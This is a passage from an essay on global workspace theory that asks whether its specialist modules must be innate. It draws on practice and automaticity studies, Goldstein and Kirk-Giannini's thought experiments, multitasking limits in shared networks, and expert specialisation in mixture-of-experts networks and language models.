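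People cannot have evolved a process for separating the letters B to L from the letters Q to Z, but practice produced one that was fast and hard to stop, two of the properties Fodor associated with modules. It also did some of a specialist's work, since it made little demand on limited capacity and its results captured attention automatically. Baars reported that the components of an automatic task often come to behave as a single unit, so a specialist assembled from parts through learning can still act as a whole.

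Practice also makes the details of a process harder to recall consciously. Many typists have to check their fingers to find out which one types the letter *g*. Baars described an experiment by Ellen Langer and Lois Imber in which people lost track of the steps in a letter-coding task after only a few trials. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recount a related experiment in which the researchers called one group of participants "Bosses" and another "Assistants" and told the Assistants they were bad at the task. The two groups did equally well while they performed the task consciously. Once it became automatic, the Assistants did worse, apparently because they could no longer check the misleading label against their own performance.

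So practice can produce at least three of the properties on Fodor's list: speed, mandatory operation and limited central accessibility. It seems to do so only when a task is consistent. This makes sense for a process that has to run without supervision, because if the right response keeps changing, something has to keep track of the current rule.

### A simulation of the handover

Dehaene and colleagues modelled this process in 1998 with the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word printed in a different colour and have to name the ink colour. Reading the word is better practised than naming the colour and interferes with it.

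Their network had units for four written colour words, four ink colours and four spoken names. The word and colour units connected directly to the name units, and the connections from the word units were stronger. A separate group of workspace units could amplify or suppress the activity of the others. At first the network read the words. When the rewarded response changed to naming the ink, the network made a series of errors, which raised a "vigilance" signal and activated the workspace. Workspace activity then varied for about 30 trials, until the network settled on a pattern that amplified the colour units and suppressed the word units.

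For some time afterwards, any lapse in workspace activity led to an error. Meanwhile, the direct connections were changing after every response, according to the rule

$$\Delta w = \varepsilon R\, S_{\text{pre}}\,(2S_{\text{post}} - 1)$$

Here *w* is the strength of a connection, ε sets the speed of learning, and *R* is +1 after a correct response and −1 after an error. *S*<sub>pre</sub> and *S*<sub>post</sub> are the activities of the sending and receiving units, between 0 and 1. Suppose the network correctly names red ink. The units for red ink and the name "red" are both close to 1, so the bracket is about 1 and the connection between them grows by about ε. If the written word is "green", its unit may still be partly active, but the unit for the name "green" is close to 0, so the bracket is about −1 and the connection between those two units weakens.

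Over many trials, the path from colours to names became strong enough to override competing paths without support from the workspace. Workspace activity faded, and the specialised processors performed the task on their own.

The simulation clearly shows that learning can move a task out of the workspace, but it does not show a specialist forming from nothing. The processors for words and colours existed from the start, and training changed only the balance between them. The initial connections between processors and workspace were random but patchy, so neighbouring workspace units tended to have similar contacts. Dehaene and colleagues called this patchiness crucial because it ensured that some part of the workspace already had suitable connections for reward to select. In Elman and colleagues' terms for innateness, the model depends on architectural constraints and leaves the rest to learning.

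### What brain scans show about practice

The model predicts that activity in areas rich in workspace neurons will fall as a task becomes routine and return after an error or a change. Dehaene and colleagues found support for this in a 1994 study by Marcus Raichle and others, who asked people to think of a suitable verb for each noun on a list. Activity in parts of the frontal lobe decreased as people practised the same list, and recovered when they received a new one.

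In 2009, Paul Dux and colleagues trained a small group of people for about two weeks to perform two simple tasks at the same time. At first, each task badly delayed the other, but by the end the delay had almost gone. Brain scans suggested that the same prefrontal region still handled both tasks but got through each of them faster. The scans gave less support to another possible explanation, that practice had created a route from perception to action that avoided the prefrontal cortex.

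A later experiment added a control group. Participants judged which of two shapes they saw, which of two sounds they heard, or both at once. Some practised these tasks for several days, while the control group practised an unrelated visual search. *Cognitive Capacity Limits Are Remediated by Practice-Induced Plasticity* attributes the reduction in capacity limits to changes in the connection between the putamen, a structure deep in the brain, and a frontal area involved in preparing movements.

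Evidence also suggests that practice makes the brain's representations of two tasks more distinct. *Stimulating prefrontal cortex facilitates training transfer by increasing representational overlap* summarises earlier findings that training reduced the overlap between the tasks' representations in frontal, parietal and subcortical regions. *Intensive task-switching training and single-task training differentially affect behavioral and neural manifestations*, a study of children, cites similar evidence linking more distinct representations to better performance. Two practised tasks may therefore interfere less with each other even though they still use the same regions.

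These findings count against the idea that a task always stops using the prefrontal cortex once it becomes automatic, but they are weaker evidence about whether it stops using the workspace. The 1998 model spreads workspace neurons over many areas in different proportions, so a prefrontal region can contain both workspace neurons and specialised ones. *Brain mechanisms of visual masking* adds that, in the model, one processor can take part in both conscious and non-conscious processing, and that top-down amplification distinguishes the conscious kind. How much a practised task interferes with another task may be more informative than which regions it activates for judging whether it still uses the workspace's limited capacity. By that standard, Dux's participants had come close to acquiring two independent specialists after two weeks.

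### Removing a feature in thought

Experiments on practice always involve people who also have unlearned abilities, such as seeing colour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use thought experiments to ask what a workspace needs in principle. They start with a system that everyone agrees is conscious, usually a human being, imagine changing one feature, and ask whether consciousness would disappear. If it would not, they conclude that the feature is unnecessary. They also ask which features explain why consciousness is useful, for example in coordinating several processes or correcting errors.

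They ended up with four conditions. According to their version of global workspace theory, a system is conscious just in case:

1. It contains a set of modules that process information in parallel.
2. These modules produce representations that compete to pass through a bottleneck into a workspace. Both the modules' activity and the current state of the workspace influence which representations win.
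3. The workspace maintains these representations and works on them, in ways that include making them more coherent with each other and over time.
4. The workspace broadcasts the results back to sufficiently many of the modules.

These conditions are a little more permissive than those of Butlin and colleagues, who require a workspace of limited capacity and a broadcast that reaches every specialist. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a person whose working memory grows from seven items to ten thousand. They think this person would be "superconscious" rather than unconscious, so a small workspace is not essential.

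They then imagine adding a module that can send information to the workspace but receive none. It seems absurd that this could make a conscious person unconscious, so they require a broadcast only to "sufficiently many" modules. This case also reduces the conflict between encapsulation and broadcasting, because a visual process that nothing in the workspace could influence might still be a useful contributor, provided enough other specialists could receive the broadcast.

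Parallel modules are among the features that survive the test, since Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report no strong intuition that a system would still be conscious if one removed all its modules and left only the workspace.

The method has limits, because people's intuitions about such cases may differ and changes that seem harmless one at a time can add up. Converting a single module to one-way communication might make no difference, but converting all of them would leave nothing to receive the broadcast. A similar caution applies to innateness. A person who learns to read remains conscious, which shows that a workspace can include a learned specialist, but not that every specialist could be learned.

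### The instant duplicate

VanRullen and Kanai's proposal requires the workspace to have been trained to translate between its specialists. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that the human workspace has had any such training. Someone might reply that normal brain development counts as training, so they imagine a machine that instantly assembles an exact physical duplicate of you from inanimate parts. The duplicate's brain, including all its specialists, would have no past, yet they think the duplicate would be conscious.

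The case is just as awkward for the claim that specialists must be innate. The duplicate has your genes, but they did not build its brain. It has colour vision that never went through development, whether on a fixed timetable or triggered by experience. If the duplicate is conscious, specialists do not have to be either innate or learned.

A defender of innateness could reply that a feature is innate if a creature's genes would normally produce it. The duplicate's colour vision would then count as innate, since the duplicate has the right genes. But this reply gives up the claim that a specialist's actual origin matters, because a machine made the duplicate's colour vision a moment ago.

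The argument works without the intuition about consciousness. Whether a system has a global workspace depends on what its parts do for each other, and the duplicate's parts would do everything that yours do. Its specialists would run in parallel, compete for entry and respond to broadcasts from the first second, so it would have a global workspace whether or not it had any experience.

The argument counts only against the conditions in Fodor's criterion that concern where a specialist came from, not those that concern how it works now. An exact copy has a different origin from the original but the same wiring, so if your specialists have dedicated circuitry, the duplicate's do too.

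### Does a specialist need a history?

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a similar creature and drew a different conclusion. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by chance, turns it into a physical replica of Davidson. This "Swampman" walks home and appears to greet his friends. Davidson denied that it could recognise them, because it had never met them. Many philosophers agree that what a mental state represents depends partly on its history.

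If so, the duplicate may lack something that a workspace needs. Suppose it sees your sister. Its face specialist produces the same pattern of activity that yours would, but no part of the duplicate has had contact with her before. If the pattern represents nobody, there is no information about her to broadcast. On this view, a workspace full of such patterns would only appear to share information.

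Someone who defines representation by its present role can reject the objection, since the duplicate's states would guide its behaviour just as your states guide yours. But if history matters, the duplicate argument fails, and the next question is what sort of history a specialist needs.

Learning can give a brain state the function of indicating something. The philosopher Fred Dretske argued that this happens when learning gives the state control over behaviour because it indicates that thing. A child who learns to read has states that came to control speech and understanding because they reliably occurred with particular written words. These states can therefore represent words, although natural selection never favoured them for doing so. Ruth Millikan, whose theory bases such functions on natural selection, also accepts that evolved learning mechanisms can give new functions to what they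 produce.

If a state could represent something only by virtue of its own evolutionary history, nothing in a reader's brain would represent a written word. That is much harder to believe than the claim that Swampman recognises nobody. The objection from history may show that specialists need a suitable past, but learned specialists have one.

### The case for keeping the criterion

One can defend the fixed-architecture criterion without claiming that any of a specialist's jobs requires a fixed architecture. The evidence for global workspace theory comes mostly from humans and monkeys. In both, evolution shaped the main pathways for sight, hearing and touch, and learned specialists developed on top of them. Nobody has studied a brain whose specialists are all learned. If a workspace depends on having some innate specialists, we could not tell from the present evidence.

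The neural version of the theory also ties the workspace to particular biological structures. Mashour and colleagues write that it "relies upon well-defined neuronal architectures", including cellular and molecular mechanisms. In the 1998 model, for example, an area's contribution to the workspace depends on how many of its neurons with long-range connections lie in certain layers of the cortex.

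Philosophers disagree about how much of this detail is essential. Functionalists define mental states by what they do, but this can be described in more or less detail. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini prefer a high-level description in terms of information. For comparison, they cite Rosa Cao (2022) on another approach, which also requires a conscious system to resemble humans in how it implements these functions. It might need a neural network with the same sudden pattern of ignition, for instance, or an attention system with similar training. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the specific pattern of ignition does not seem necessary for coherent action. They also think a high-level description is more appropriate even for people, because Baars and others locate the human workspace in changing activity across many brain regions.

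The unresolved dispute about implementation bears mainly on hardwiring and on what a specialist is made of. A circuit acquired by learning to read is made of the same kinds of neurons as one that matured without instruction. The instant duplicate would match a human being at every level of implementation but have no innate specialists. If conscious systems did need an attention system with human-like training, that would be a reason to require learning.

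The limits of the evidence are a better reason for caution, because they make it risky to generalise from human brains, where learned and unlearned specialists work together, to a system in which every specialist is learned. But they give no reason to doubt that the learned specialists in human brains do the same jobs as the unlearned ones, since some of the evidence for the theory comes from people reading words, which is a learned skill.

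## Specialists that share circuitry or change over time

In a 1975 experiment by Shaffer, people repeated aloud a text they heard while typing another text they saw. After a little practice they could do both reasonably well. Typing what they heard while reading aloud what they saw was virtually impossible even after long practice, although both combinations use the ears, eyes, voice and hands.

Musslick, Saxe and colleagues, in *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, attribute the difference to the mental representations the tasks share. Repeating speech needs only the sounds of words, and copy-typing needs only their spellings. Taking dictation turns sounds into spellings, while reading aloud turns spellings into sounds, so both tasks need both representations, but for different words. Reading aloud suffered interference even though reading is a textbook example of an automatic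 process.

The experiment points to a problem for a workspace, whether its specialists are innate or learned. The specialists have to work in parallel, but if Anderson is right about neural reuse, a typical brain region belongs to several functional modules. Specialists that need the same circuit at the same time may therefore interfere with each other.

### Tasks as links

In *Topological limits to the parallel processing capability of network architectures*, Petri and Musslick (2021) express this idea mathematically. They treat a task as a link from one kind of input, such as colour, to one kind of output, such as speech. Two tasks conflict if they share an input or an output, or if the network has learned a third task that links the input of one to the output of the other. The network's parallel capacity is the size of the largest set of tasks in which no two conflict.

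Consider a network that looks at cards with a colour word on them, such as "green" in red ink. It may learn up to three tasks:

| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the word aloud | Word | Speech |
| Pointing to a patch of the ink colour | Colour | Hand |
| Naming the ink colour | Colour | Speech |

If the network has learned only to read and to point, the two tasks share nothing and can run together, so its capacity is 2. If it then learns to name colours, naming conflicts with reading, because both use speech, and with pointing, because both start from colour. Reading and pointing now conflict too. Pointing requires the network to let colour information through, and reading aloud requires the speech units to respond, so doing both opens the route from colour to speech, and the colour's name competes with the written word to be spoken. All three tasks now conflict with one another,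 so the capacity falls to 1, although neither of the original tasks has changed.

Reading and pointing conflict because naming and pointing use the same colour units in the middle of the network. Musslick and colleagues compare two ways of wiring a network for these three tasks and a fourth, pointing in response to a word. With two colours and two words, the shared version needs four middle units and eight connections from them to the outputs. The other version gives each task its own middle units, and needs eight units and sixteen connections. This version can read and point at the same time because it can activate the colour units for pointing without activating those for naming.

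Dedicated circuitry is therefore useful in a workspace system, but whether it is innate makes no difference. The analysis depends only on which links exist and what they share, so the result is the same whether genes or practice wired the network.

To test the predictions, Petri and Musslick trained 400 small networks on 4 to 30 tasks each, forcing tasks with the same input to share their middle-layer representations completely. Accuracy on even the best combination of tasks dropped once the number of tasks exceeded the predicted capacity. In an earlier version of the work, *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2017), Petri, Musslick and colleagues inferred the conflicts from activity in trained networks as they performed one task at a time. Across 480 networks, the resulting predictions almost perfectly matched the number of tasks the networks could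 perform at once. The same method might work on brain recordings, so researchers would not have to test every combination of tasks.

As Petri and colleagues acknowledge, the model simplifies conflict by treating interference as all-or-nothing and equally bad for both tasks, whereas in a brain a small overlap might only slow one of them down. Sharing does no harm when both tasks need the shared circuit in the same state. For example, if the word "red" is printed in red ink, the stray signal from colour to speech supports the right answer.

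### Why a larger network may not help

Simulations by Feng and colleagues in 2014, which Musslick and colleagues describe, suggest that collisions between tasks are not rare, even with billions of neurons available. Feng and colleagues looked for the number of tasks a network should attempt at once to get the best overall performance. In one of their two models, when each task overlapped with 20 per cent of the others, the best number stayed below 14 even in a network with 1,000 tasks. Across a wide range of settings in both models, the limit was between 10 and 30.

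Petri and Musslick's mathematics helps to explain this. The maximum capacity does grow in proportion to the size of the network, but only particular sets of tasks reach it. Suppose instead that circumstances pick *n* tasks at random, and that any two tasks conflict with probability *q*. In simplified form, the probability that all *n* can run together is about

$$P(n) \approx (1-q)^{n(n-1)/2}$$

The exponent is the number of pairs among *n* tasks, because the tasks can all run together only if no pair conflicts. If *q* is 0.2, two tasks can run together 80 per cent of the time, three tasks 51 per cent and five tasks 11 per cent. For ten tasks, which form 45 pairs, the chance is less than one in 20,000. A larger network offers more tasks, but the formula does not include network size, so if the same proportion of pairs conflict, a random set of *n* tasks is no more likely to be compatible.

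Alon, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking*, studied the worst case rather than a random one. They pointed out that a network may be able to run one large set of tasks together and still fail badly on another set that matters more. One of their examples is a network shaped like a cube, with four inputs and four outputs at the corners and a task along each edge. Some pairs of tasks can run together, but there are also four tasks, no two of which share an input or output, where every pair conflicts through another edge.

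Alon and colleagues proved that this problem gets worse as networks become more densely connected. If every input and output has *d* links, there is always some set of tasks, using each input and output exactly once, of which only a fraction of about 1/√*d* can run at once. Quadrupling *d* roughly halves this limit, and the limit is even lower in networks with more than two layers. But they also constructed networks in which at least half of any sufficiently small set of tasks can run together.

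A workspace doesn't need every combination of its specialists to be available, so these results need not be discouraging. Sight, hearing, balance and memory have to work at the same time almost constantly, as when someone walks, talks and watches the traffic, but a person seldom needs to take dictation and read aloud at once. Evolution or practice could keep the first group's circuitry separate and let overlap build up elsewhere. Conflicts would then be spread unevenly across tasks, and Petri and Musslick's analysis shows that this gives higher capacity for the same average number of conflicts per task.

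### Faster learning at the cost of parallel work

Musslick and colleagues use an analogy with roads to explain why a brain would share so much circuitry when sharing causes conflicts. Where two routes cross, an overpass lets traffic flow freely on both but takes time and money to build. An intersection is quicker and cheaper to build and lets drivers turn, but somebody has to control the traffic.

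Sharing representations mainly reduces how much a network has to learn. When naming and pointing use the same colour units, practice at either task improves a representation that both can use. With separate units, the network has to learn to distinguish the colours twice. Sharing also simplifies control. In Musslick and colleagues' scheme, a network with three kinds of input and three kinds of output needs six control units if its tasks share representations, one for each kind of input and one for each kind of output. With separate representations, it needs nine, one for each combination of input and output.

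*Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) reports that earlier work had shown, in simulations and mathematically, that networks that share representations learn faster but lose some of their ability to perform tasks at the same time. It adds that this work was limited to shallow networks and simple tasks. The direction of the effect is easy to understand, but these early results give little idea of how large it would be in anything like a brain.

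A system that can learn tasks with either shared or separate representations has to weigh faster learning against greater multitasking capacity later. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) models this choice for an ideal, reward-maximizing learner. Over a large range of conditions, sharing was the optimal choice, even though separate representations would have allowed more multitasking and served the learner best in the long run. This shows that heavy sharing need not be a defect, but it cannot establish that brains make the same choice, because the model only describes what would be rational under its assumptions.

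It also suggests that a learned specialist will probably borrow representations that other skills already use, and interfere with those skills at first. If a person often has to do two tasks at once, separate representations become worth the extra learning. This fits the evidence that practice makes the brain's representations of two tasks more distinct. On this view, a specialist may acquire dedicated circuitry late, and only to the extent that its circumstances require.

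### Taking turns

Specialists that share a circuit can also use it one after the other. Musslick and colleagues describe a continuum from finishing one task before starting the next, through rapid switching between tasks, to performing them in parallel. An observer who sees only the results might struggle to tell rapid switching from parallel processing, as when a computer runs several programs on a single processor.

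Would a system that only takes turns satisfy GWT-1, the condition that specialised systems can operate in parallel? Read literally, it would not. But what the workspace needs from parallel work is several results that are ready to compete when it selects one. Suppose the workspace takes 300 milliseconds over each selection, and a shared circuit can produce a result in 50. The circuit could then serve six specialists between one selection and the next, and from the workspace's side little would be missing. (Artificial networks have another way round the problem, since they can run copies of the same weights side by side.)

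Switching a brain circuit from one specialist to another causes problems. Activity may persist in the circuit after the first specialist has finished, so the next one must either start late or run alongside the leftover activity. A specialist interrupted partway through its work also needs its intermediate results stored somewhere. Some jobs can't be interrupted. For example, a person who stopped monitoring her balance while she read a street sign might fall over. Taking turns therefore suits specialists that work in brief bursts, while those that have to work continuously need circuits free of conflicting demands.

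Musslick and colleagues draw a broader conclusion that bears on the workspace itself. Psychologists have long attributed our difficulty in doing two demanding things at once to a central mechanism with limited capacity. Musslick and colleagues think this mistakes the remedy for the cause. In their view, control has no such limit of its own, and it restricts people to one task at a time to keep tasks from interfering with each other in shared circuits.

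If Petri and Musslick are right, failures at multitasking are weaker evidence for a small workspace than theorists have assumed. Shaffer's typists, for instance, had trouble with one pair of tasks and not the other, which limited central capacity alone does not easily explain. The two accounts are compatible, though, because a workspace is itself a shared representation, probably the most widely shared one in the system. By Petri and Musslick's rules, any two tasks that have to pass different contents through it will conflict there, however well separated the specialists are at either end. This gives a reason why a workspace would have to work serially while its specialists do not.

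### Modules that exist for a moment

Once specialists share circuits, it becomes harder to say which specialists a system has. Arthur Juliani and colleagues proposed an answer in 2022, when they made the ability to interact with a dynamic set of modules their first condition for a global workspace. They accept that the brain's anatomy is largely fixed, but hold that what counts as a module at a given time is "dynamically determined based on population activity across multiple brain regions" (quoted in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini).

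On this view, a list of the brain's specialists would be correct only for one moment. A group of neurons might belong to a specialist for faces now and to one for tools a second later, depending on which other neurons are active with it.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a workspace does not need a changing set of modules. They imagine a conscious system whose workspace connects to different modules at different times. Someone then installs permanent connections to all of them, some of which are idle at any given moment. It is hard to believe that installing the last connection would end the system's consciousness. In a second version, the system can gain and lose modules until someone fixes the set. They think this would at most limit the range of experiences the system could have.

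If the intuitions are sound, they show only that a workspace does not need change. It might still work despite a great deal of change, and whether it can is what matters for learned specialists. Juliani and colleagues' condition is too strong as a requirement, but their description of the brain may still be right.

Shanahan (2010), in *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, describes one way such temporary specialists could work, in which brain processes form coalitions, stay together for a while and then break apart. Some coalitions have worked before, and others are new. He argues that the workspace makes the new ones possible because its broadcasts can carry information about a situation to all the processes relevant to it, even if they have never worked together.

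If someone asks you to tap the table whenever you hear the name of an animal, within seconds you link word recognition, knowledge about animals and finger movement into a working arrangement, which is gone a few minutes later. The parts of this new arrangement have been with you for years, which makes it much easier to see how such a brief specialist could exchange information with the rest of the mind.

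If specialists were defined by momentary activity alone, any neurons that happened to fire together would qualify. A temporary coalition counts as a specialist only if it does one kind of processing throughout its exchange with the workspace.

### Reading a changing code

Specialists that change can keep using a workspace only if their codes, the patterns of activity that stand for particular contents, remain readable. If a face specialist uses one pattern for your sister and learning gradually replaces it with another, systems that read the old pattern may mistake her for someone else or fail to recognize her.

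How serious this is depends on how information gets into and out of the workspace. In VanRullen and Kanai's proposal, the workspace copies the selected module's activity pattern and broadcasts it to the other modules. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that literal copying requires each neuron in one space to have a functional counterpart in the other. Such a system would be fragile, because a specialist that moved to different neurons would lose its counterparts. Learned translation is more robust, because a translator that learned the old code can learn the new one, given enough examples before the code changes again.

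A specialist can also change internally while keeping the form of its output the same. A reader who becomes faster at recognising words may be using different visual cues from before, but other specialists don't have to adapt if the result still reaches the language system in the same form. If that form does change, other specialists can adjust as long as they learn faster than it changes.

A workspace makes it easier to add new specialists. Suppose ten specialists each use their own code. If each had to read every other directly, the system would need 90 one-way translations, and an eleventh specialist would add 20 more. With a common workspace code, each specialist needs one translation into it and one out of it, so ten specialists need 20 translations and an eleventh adds only two. The existing translations can stay the same as long as the new specialist learns to use the common code.

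The workspace then needs much of the stability that the specialists would otherwise need. If the common code drifted, every translation would be out of date at once. A designer who wanted to keep one component fixed would therefore do better to choose the common code than any of the specialists.

Change causes more problems when specialists share circuitry. If practice at naming colours alters the colour units, it also alters what those units send to the system for pointing, even though that system has had no practice. Separate circuits would confine the effects of learning to the specialist that is learning.

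### How long a specialist must last

For a single exchange, a specialist has to stay organised long enough to produce a result and get it into the workspace. In people, brain activity for noticed and unnoticed stimuli diverges about 200 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus, so the specialist probably needs to last a few hundred milliseconds. It might then dissolve without harm if the workspace can maintain the content by itself.

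The receivers have to last a little longer. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Baars held that a content needs both strong activation and positive signals from the specialists receiving it to stay in the workspace. He was thinking of how a constant stimulus fades from consciousness as one gets used to it, presumably because it no longer gives the receivers new information. On this account, a receiver has to last long enough to take in the broadcast, process it and respond. This might take a second or less, though that is a rough estimate and would differ for a machine that runs at another speed.

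Longer tasks require specialists to be stable over a longer period. Someone planning a dinner party may consult her memory of the guests several times in ten minutes, and each query works only if the specialist that answered the last one is still available or can form again in much the same way. Learning requires stability for even longer. A translation that takes weeks to acquire is useful only if the codes on both sides stay roughly the same for weeks afterwards, and a memory stored this year is of little use next year if nothing can read it.

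None of these jobs requires a specialist to stay the same for life. A child's reading circuit may keep changing for years while she reads well with it every day, because reading each word takes a fraction of a second and the rest of her brain has months to adjust to each change. Other specialists would not have to adjust to a hardwired circuit, but such a circuit could not have learned to read.

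## How gradient descent produces specialised parts

An untrained artificial neural network cannot do anything useful. Its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, are usually random. Gradient descent changes them a little at a time in the direction that reduces the network's error. Networks trained this way often develop parts that do different jobs, although nobody assigned the jobs. These networks are a good test of whether specialists need an innate plan, because a researcher can inspect everything a network started with.

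### Early advantages and conflicting tasks

Two parts of a network with the same connections and starting weights will stay identical, because every error gives them the same correction. Random starting weights prevent this. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two channels, and each channel passes its input through two weights in a row. Both weights are 0.5 in the first channel and 0.1 in the second, so for an input of 1 the channels contribute 0.25 and 0.01. The correction to each weight is proportional to the other weight in its channel, since changing one weight has little effect on the output when the other is small. The first channel's weights therefore change five times as fast as the second's. If the correct output is 1 and training proceeds in small steps, the first channel will supply about 0.96 of it by the time the error reaches zero.

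The second channel then stays weak, because there is no error left to correct. It could still learn something else, but nothing so far would train it to. If the first channel could handle every task equally well, it might end up doing all of them.

Gradient descent favours separating tasks that interfere with each other, provided the network has some way to keep their corrections apart. Suppose one task needs a weight to be 1 and another needs it to be −1. If they share the weight, training on each task undoes the other's corrections, and the best compromise is 0, which suits neither. If each task has its own weight, both succeed. When two tasks need the same value, the network learns them faster if they share the weight.

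### The mixture of experts

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, designed a system that does this. It consists of several small networks, the experts, each of which learns to handle some of the training cases. A separate gating network looks at each input and decides how far to rely on each expert. It gives expert *i* a score *x*<sub>i</sub> and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

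$$p_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Earlier systems blended the experts' outputs in these proportions and compared the blend with the correct answer. If *d* is the correct answer and *o*<sub>i</sub> is the output of expert *i*, the error was

$$E = \Big\| d - \sum_i p_i\, o_i \Big\|^2$$

Jacobs and colleagues pointed out that this error makes the experts depend on one another. If the correct answer is 10 and two equally weighted experts answer 4 and 16, their blend is correct, although each expert is wrong by 6. Each expert learns to cancel the error the others leave, so a change in one changes what all the others have to do. Such systems tend to use many experts for every case.

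Jacobs and colleagues instead imagined that the gate picks a single expert at random, using the probabilities, and that this expert has to produce the whole answer. The expected error is then the average of the experts' own squared errors, which is 36 in the example. This version worked, but they got better results from a related one:

$$E = -\log \sum_i p_i\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\|d - o_i\|^2}$$

This error is small if the gate gives a high probability to an expert whose answer is nearly right. Differentiating it shows how training corrects the output of expert *i*:

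$$-\frac{\partial E}{\partial o_i} = h_i\,(d - o_i), \qquad h_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\|d-o_i\|^2}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\|d-o_j\|^2}}$$

The quantity *h*<sub>i</sub> is expert *i*'s share of the learning signal. *Mixtures-of-Experts* (Jacobs, 2008), a later teaching handout, explains it in terms of probability. Before the answer is known, *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that expert *i* is the right one for the case, and *h*<sub>i</sub> is that probability afterwards.

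Suppose two experts have equal gate probabilities and squared errors of 1 and 4. Their exponential terms are *e*<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 0.607, and *e*<sup>−2</sup>, or about 0.135. The gate probabilities cancel out, so the better expert's share is 0.607 / (0.607 + 0.135), or about 82 per cent. Each expert's correction is its share multiplied by its distance from the target, which is 1 for the better expert and 2 for the worse. The corrections are therefore about 0.82 and 0.36, and the better expert receives about 69 per cent of the total. With the simpler error, the average of the squared errors, the worse expert would receive twice as much correction as the better one, which would slow the division of labour.

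The gate learns from the same quantity. Its score for an expert changes in proportion to *h*<sub>i</sub> − *p*<sub>i</sub>, so here the better expert's score rises in proportion to 0.32 and the other's falls by the same amount. If this raised the better expert's probability to 0.7 on similar cases, its share of the signal would be about 91 per cent, even if neither expert had improved. According to Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, the gate ends up giving one expert a probability near 1 on almost every case. The other experts then receive hardly any correction from that case, so it no longer interferes with what they are learning.

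### Dividing up the vowels

Jacobs and colleagues tested the system on four vowels spoken by 75 people, with two frequency measurements for each sound. The vowels form two overlapping pairs, and each expert could draw only one straight line between categories. The gate initially gave all the experts equal weight, and they all moved towards the same compromise line for the four vowels. Then some experts began to receive slightly more error from one pair than from the other, and their lines moved apart. In one run with eight experts, one expert learned to separate the first pair, while two others shared the work of separating the second.

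A mixture of four experts needed an average of 1,124 passes through the training data to reach the target error, compared with 2,209 for an ordinary network of about the same size. Both then classified 90 per cent of the test cases correctly, so here specialization made learning faster but not more accurate. Only two or three experts remained in use at the end of each run, whether the system had started with four or eight, so the problem influenced the number of specialists more than the design did.

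On a harder task with ten vowels, Nowlan and Hinton found that a mixture also made fewer mistakes on new speakers than a single network did, 15.1 per cent against 23.3 per cent. The experts' specialties depended on what the gate received. When it received only the sound frequencies, it always sent the four vowels made at the front of the mouth to the same expert. When it received the speaker's identity instead, it tended to divide the cases by speaker, and in a typical run one expert handled 84 per cent of the men and another handled 87 per cent of the children.

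A mixture of experts has some of the fixed architecture that Fodor described, because its designer gives each expert its own circuitry before training. But this dedicated circuitry has no particular function until the system learns one, and that function may depend on small accidents early in training.

### What experts in large language models do

Many large language models now contain mixtures of experts, mainly because the design saves computation. A component called a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of the experts in a layer, and the others don't process it. Designers don't assign the experts specialities, so researchers have to work out what each one specialises in after training.

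Researchers have disagreed about what experts specialise in, and *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes two camps. Some studies, including Muennighoff et al. (2025), suggested that experts specialise in broad subjects such as biology or programming. Others suggested that the router mostly responds to particular tokens or to grammar.

Herbst and colleagues think both views are incomplete. For each of hundreds of experts, they collected passages on which it was highly active, then used one language model to propose a description of its role and another to test that description on new passages. They concluded that a typical expert performs a fairly narrow operation, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting documents. Such an expert works within one subject, but calling it an expert on that subject would be misleading.

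They also compared the neurons inside experts with those in ordinary networks, using 58 concepts and 12 models. A single neuron in an expert often indicated a concept almost as well as a large group of neurons did, which was less true of ordinary networks. The difference was greater in models that used a smaller fraction of their experts for each token. However, the tests on experts included only tokens the router had sent to them, so the router had already done some of the sorting.

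Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for specialization among neurons, wherever they were in the model. They gave six models samples of text from domains including mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese, and selected the 6.25 per cent of neurons that contributed most to each sample. The sets of neurons selected for two samples from the same domain overlapped by 58 to 74 per cent. Sets from different domains overlapped by only 15 to 24 per cent, though this was still well above the 6.25 per cent expected by chance.

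A typical expert contained neurons important to several domains, but some experts had a disproportionate number for one domain, and the router tended to send those experts more text from that domain. This helps to explain why earlier researchers disagreed, since an expert can be measurably biased towards medicine and still process a lot of text on other subjects. The neurons used also depended on the format of the text. Multiple-choice questions and ordinary text generation on the same kind of content relied on sets of neurons that overlapped by only about 35 per cent.

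Zhou and colleagues also found that during pre-training, the main phase of training, the ranking of neurons by importance kept changing even when the ranking of whole experts looked stable. Neuron rankings at successive checkpoints typically had correlations of 0.84 to 0.94, compared with more than 0.99 in the later phase that adapts a model for use. An expert can therefore keep roughly the same importance while its most important neurons change.

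### Networks with no built-in experts

Specialised parts can also form in a network without experts or a gate. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained a single recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, on many tasks of the kind psychologists use, such as comparing two stimuli or remembering one of them. Groups of units came to specialise in particular tasks, and disabling a group impaired the tasks it served.

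The amount of visible specialisation depended on a general property of the units, namely how they responded to their input. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, repeated part of the work with two kinds of unit and a pair of unrelated tasks. With "softplus" units, whose output is near zero for negative input and keeps rising for positive input, 74 per cent of units specialised in one of the two tasks. With "tanh" units, whose output levels off in both directions, only 30 per cent did. The training and tasks were of the same kind in both cases.

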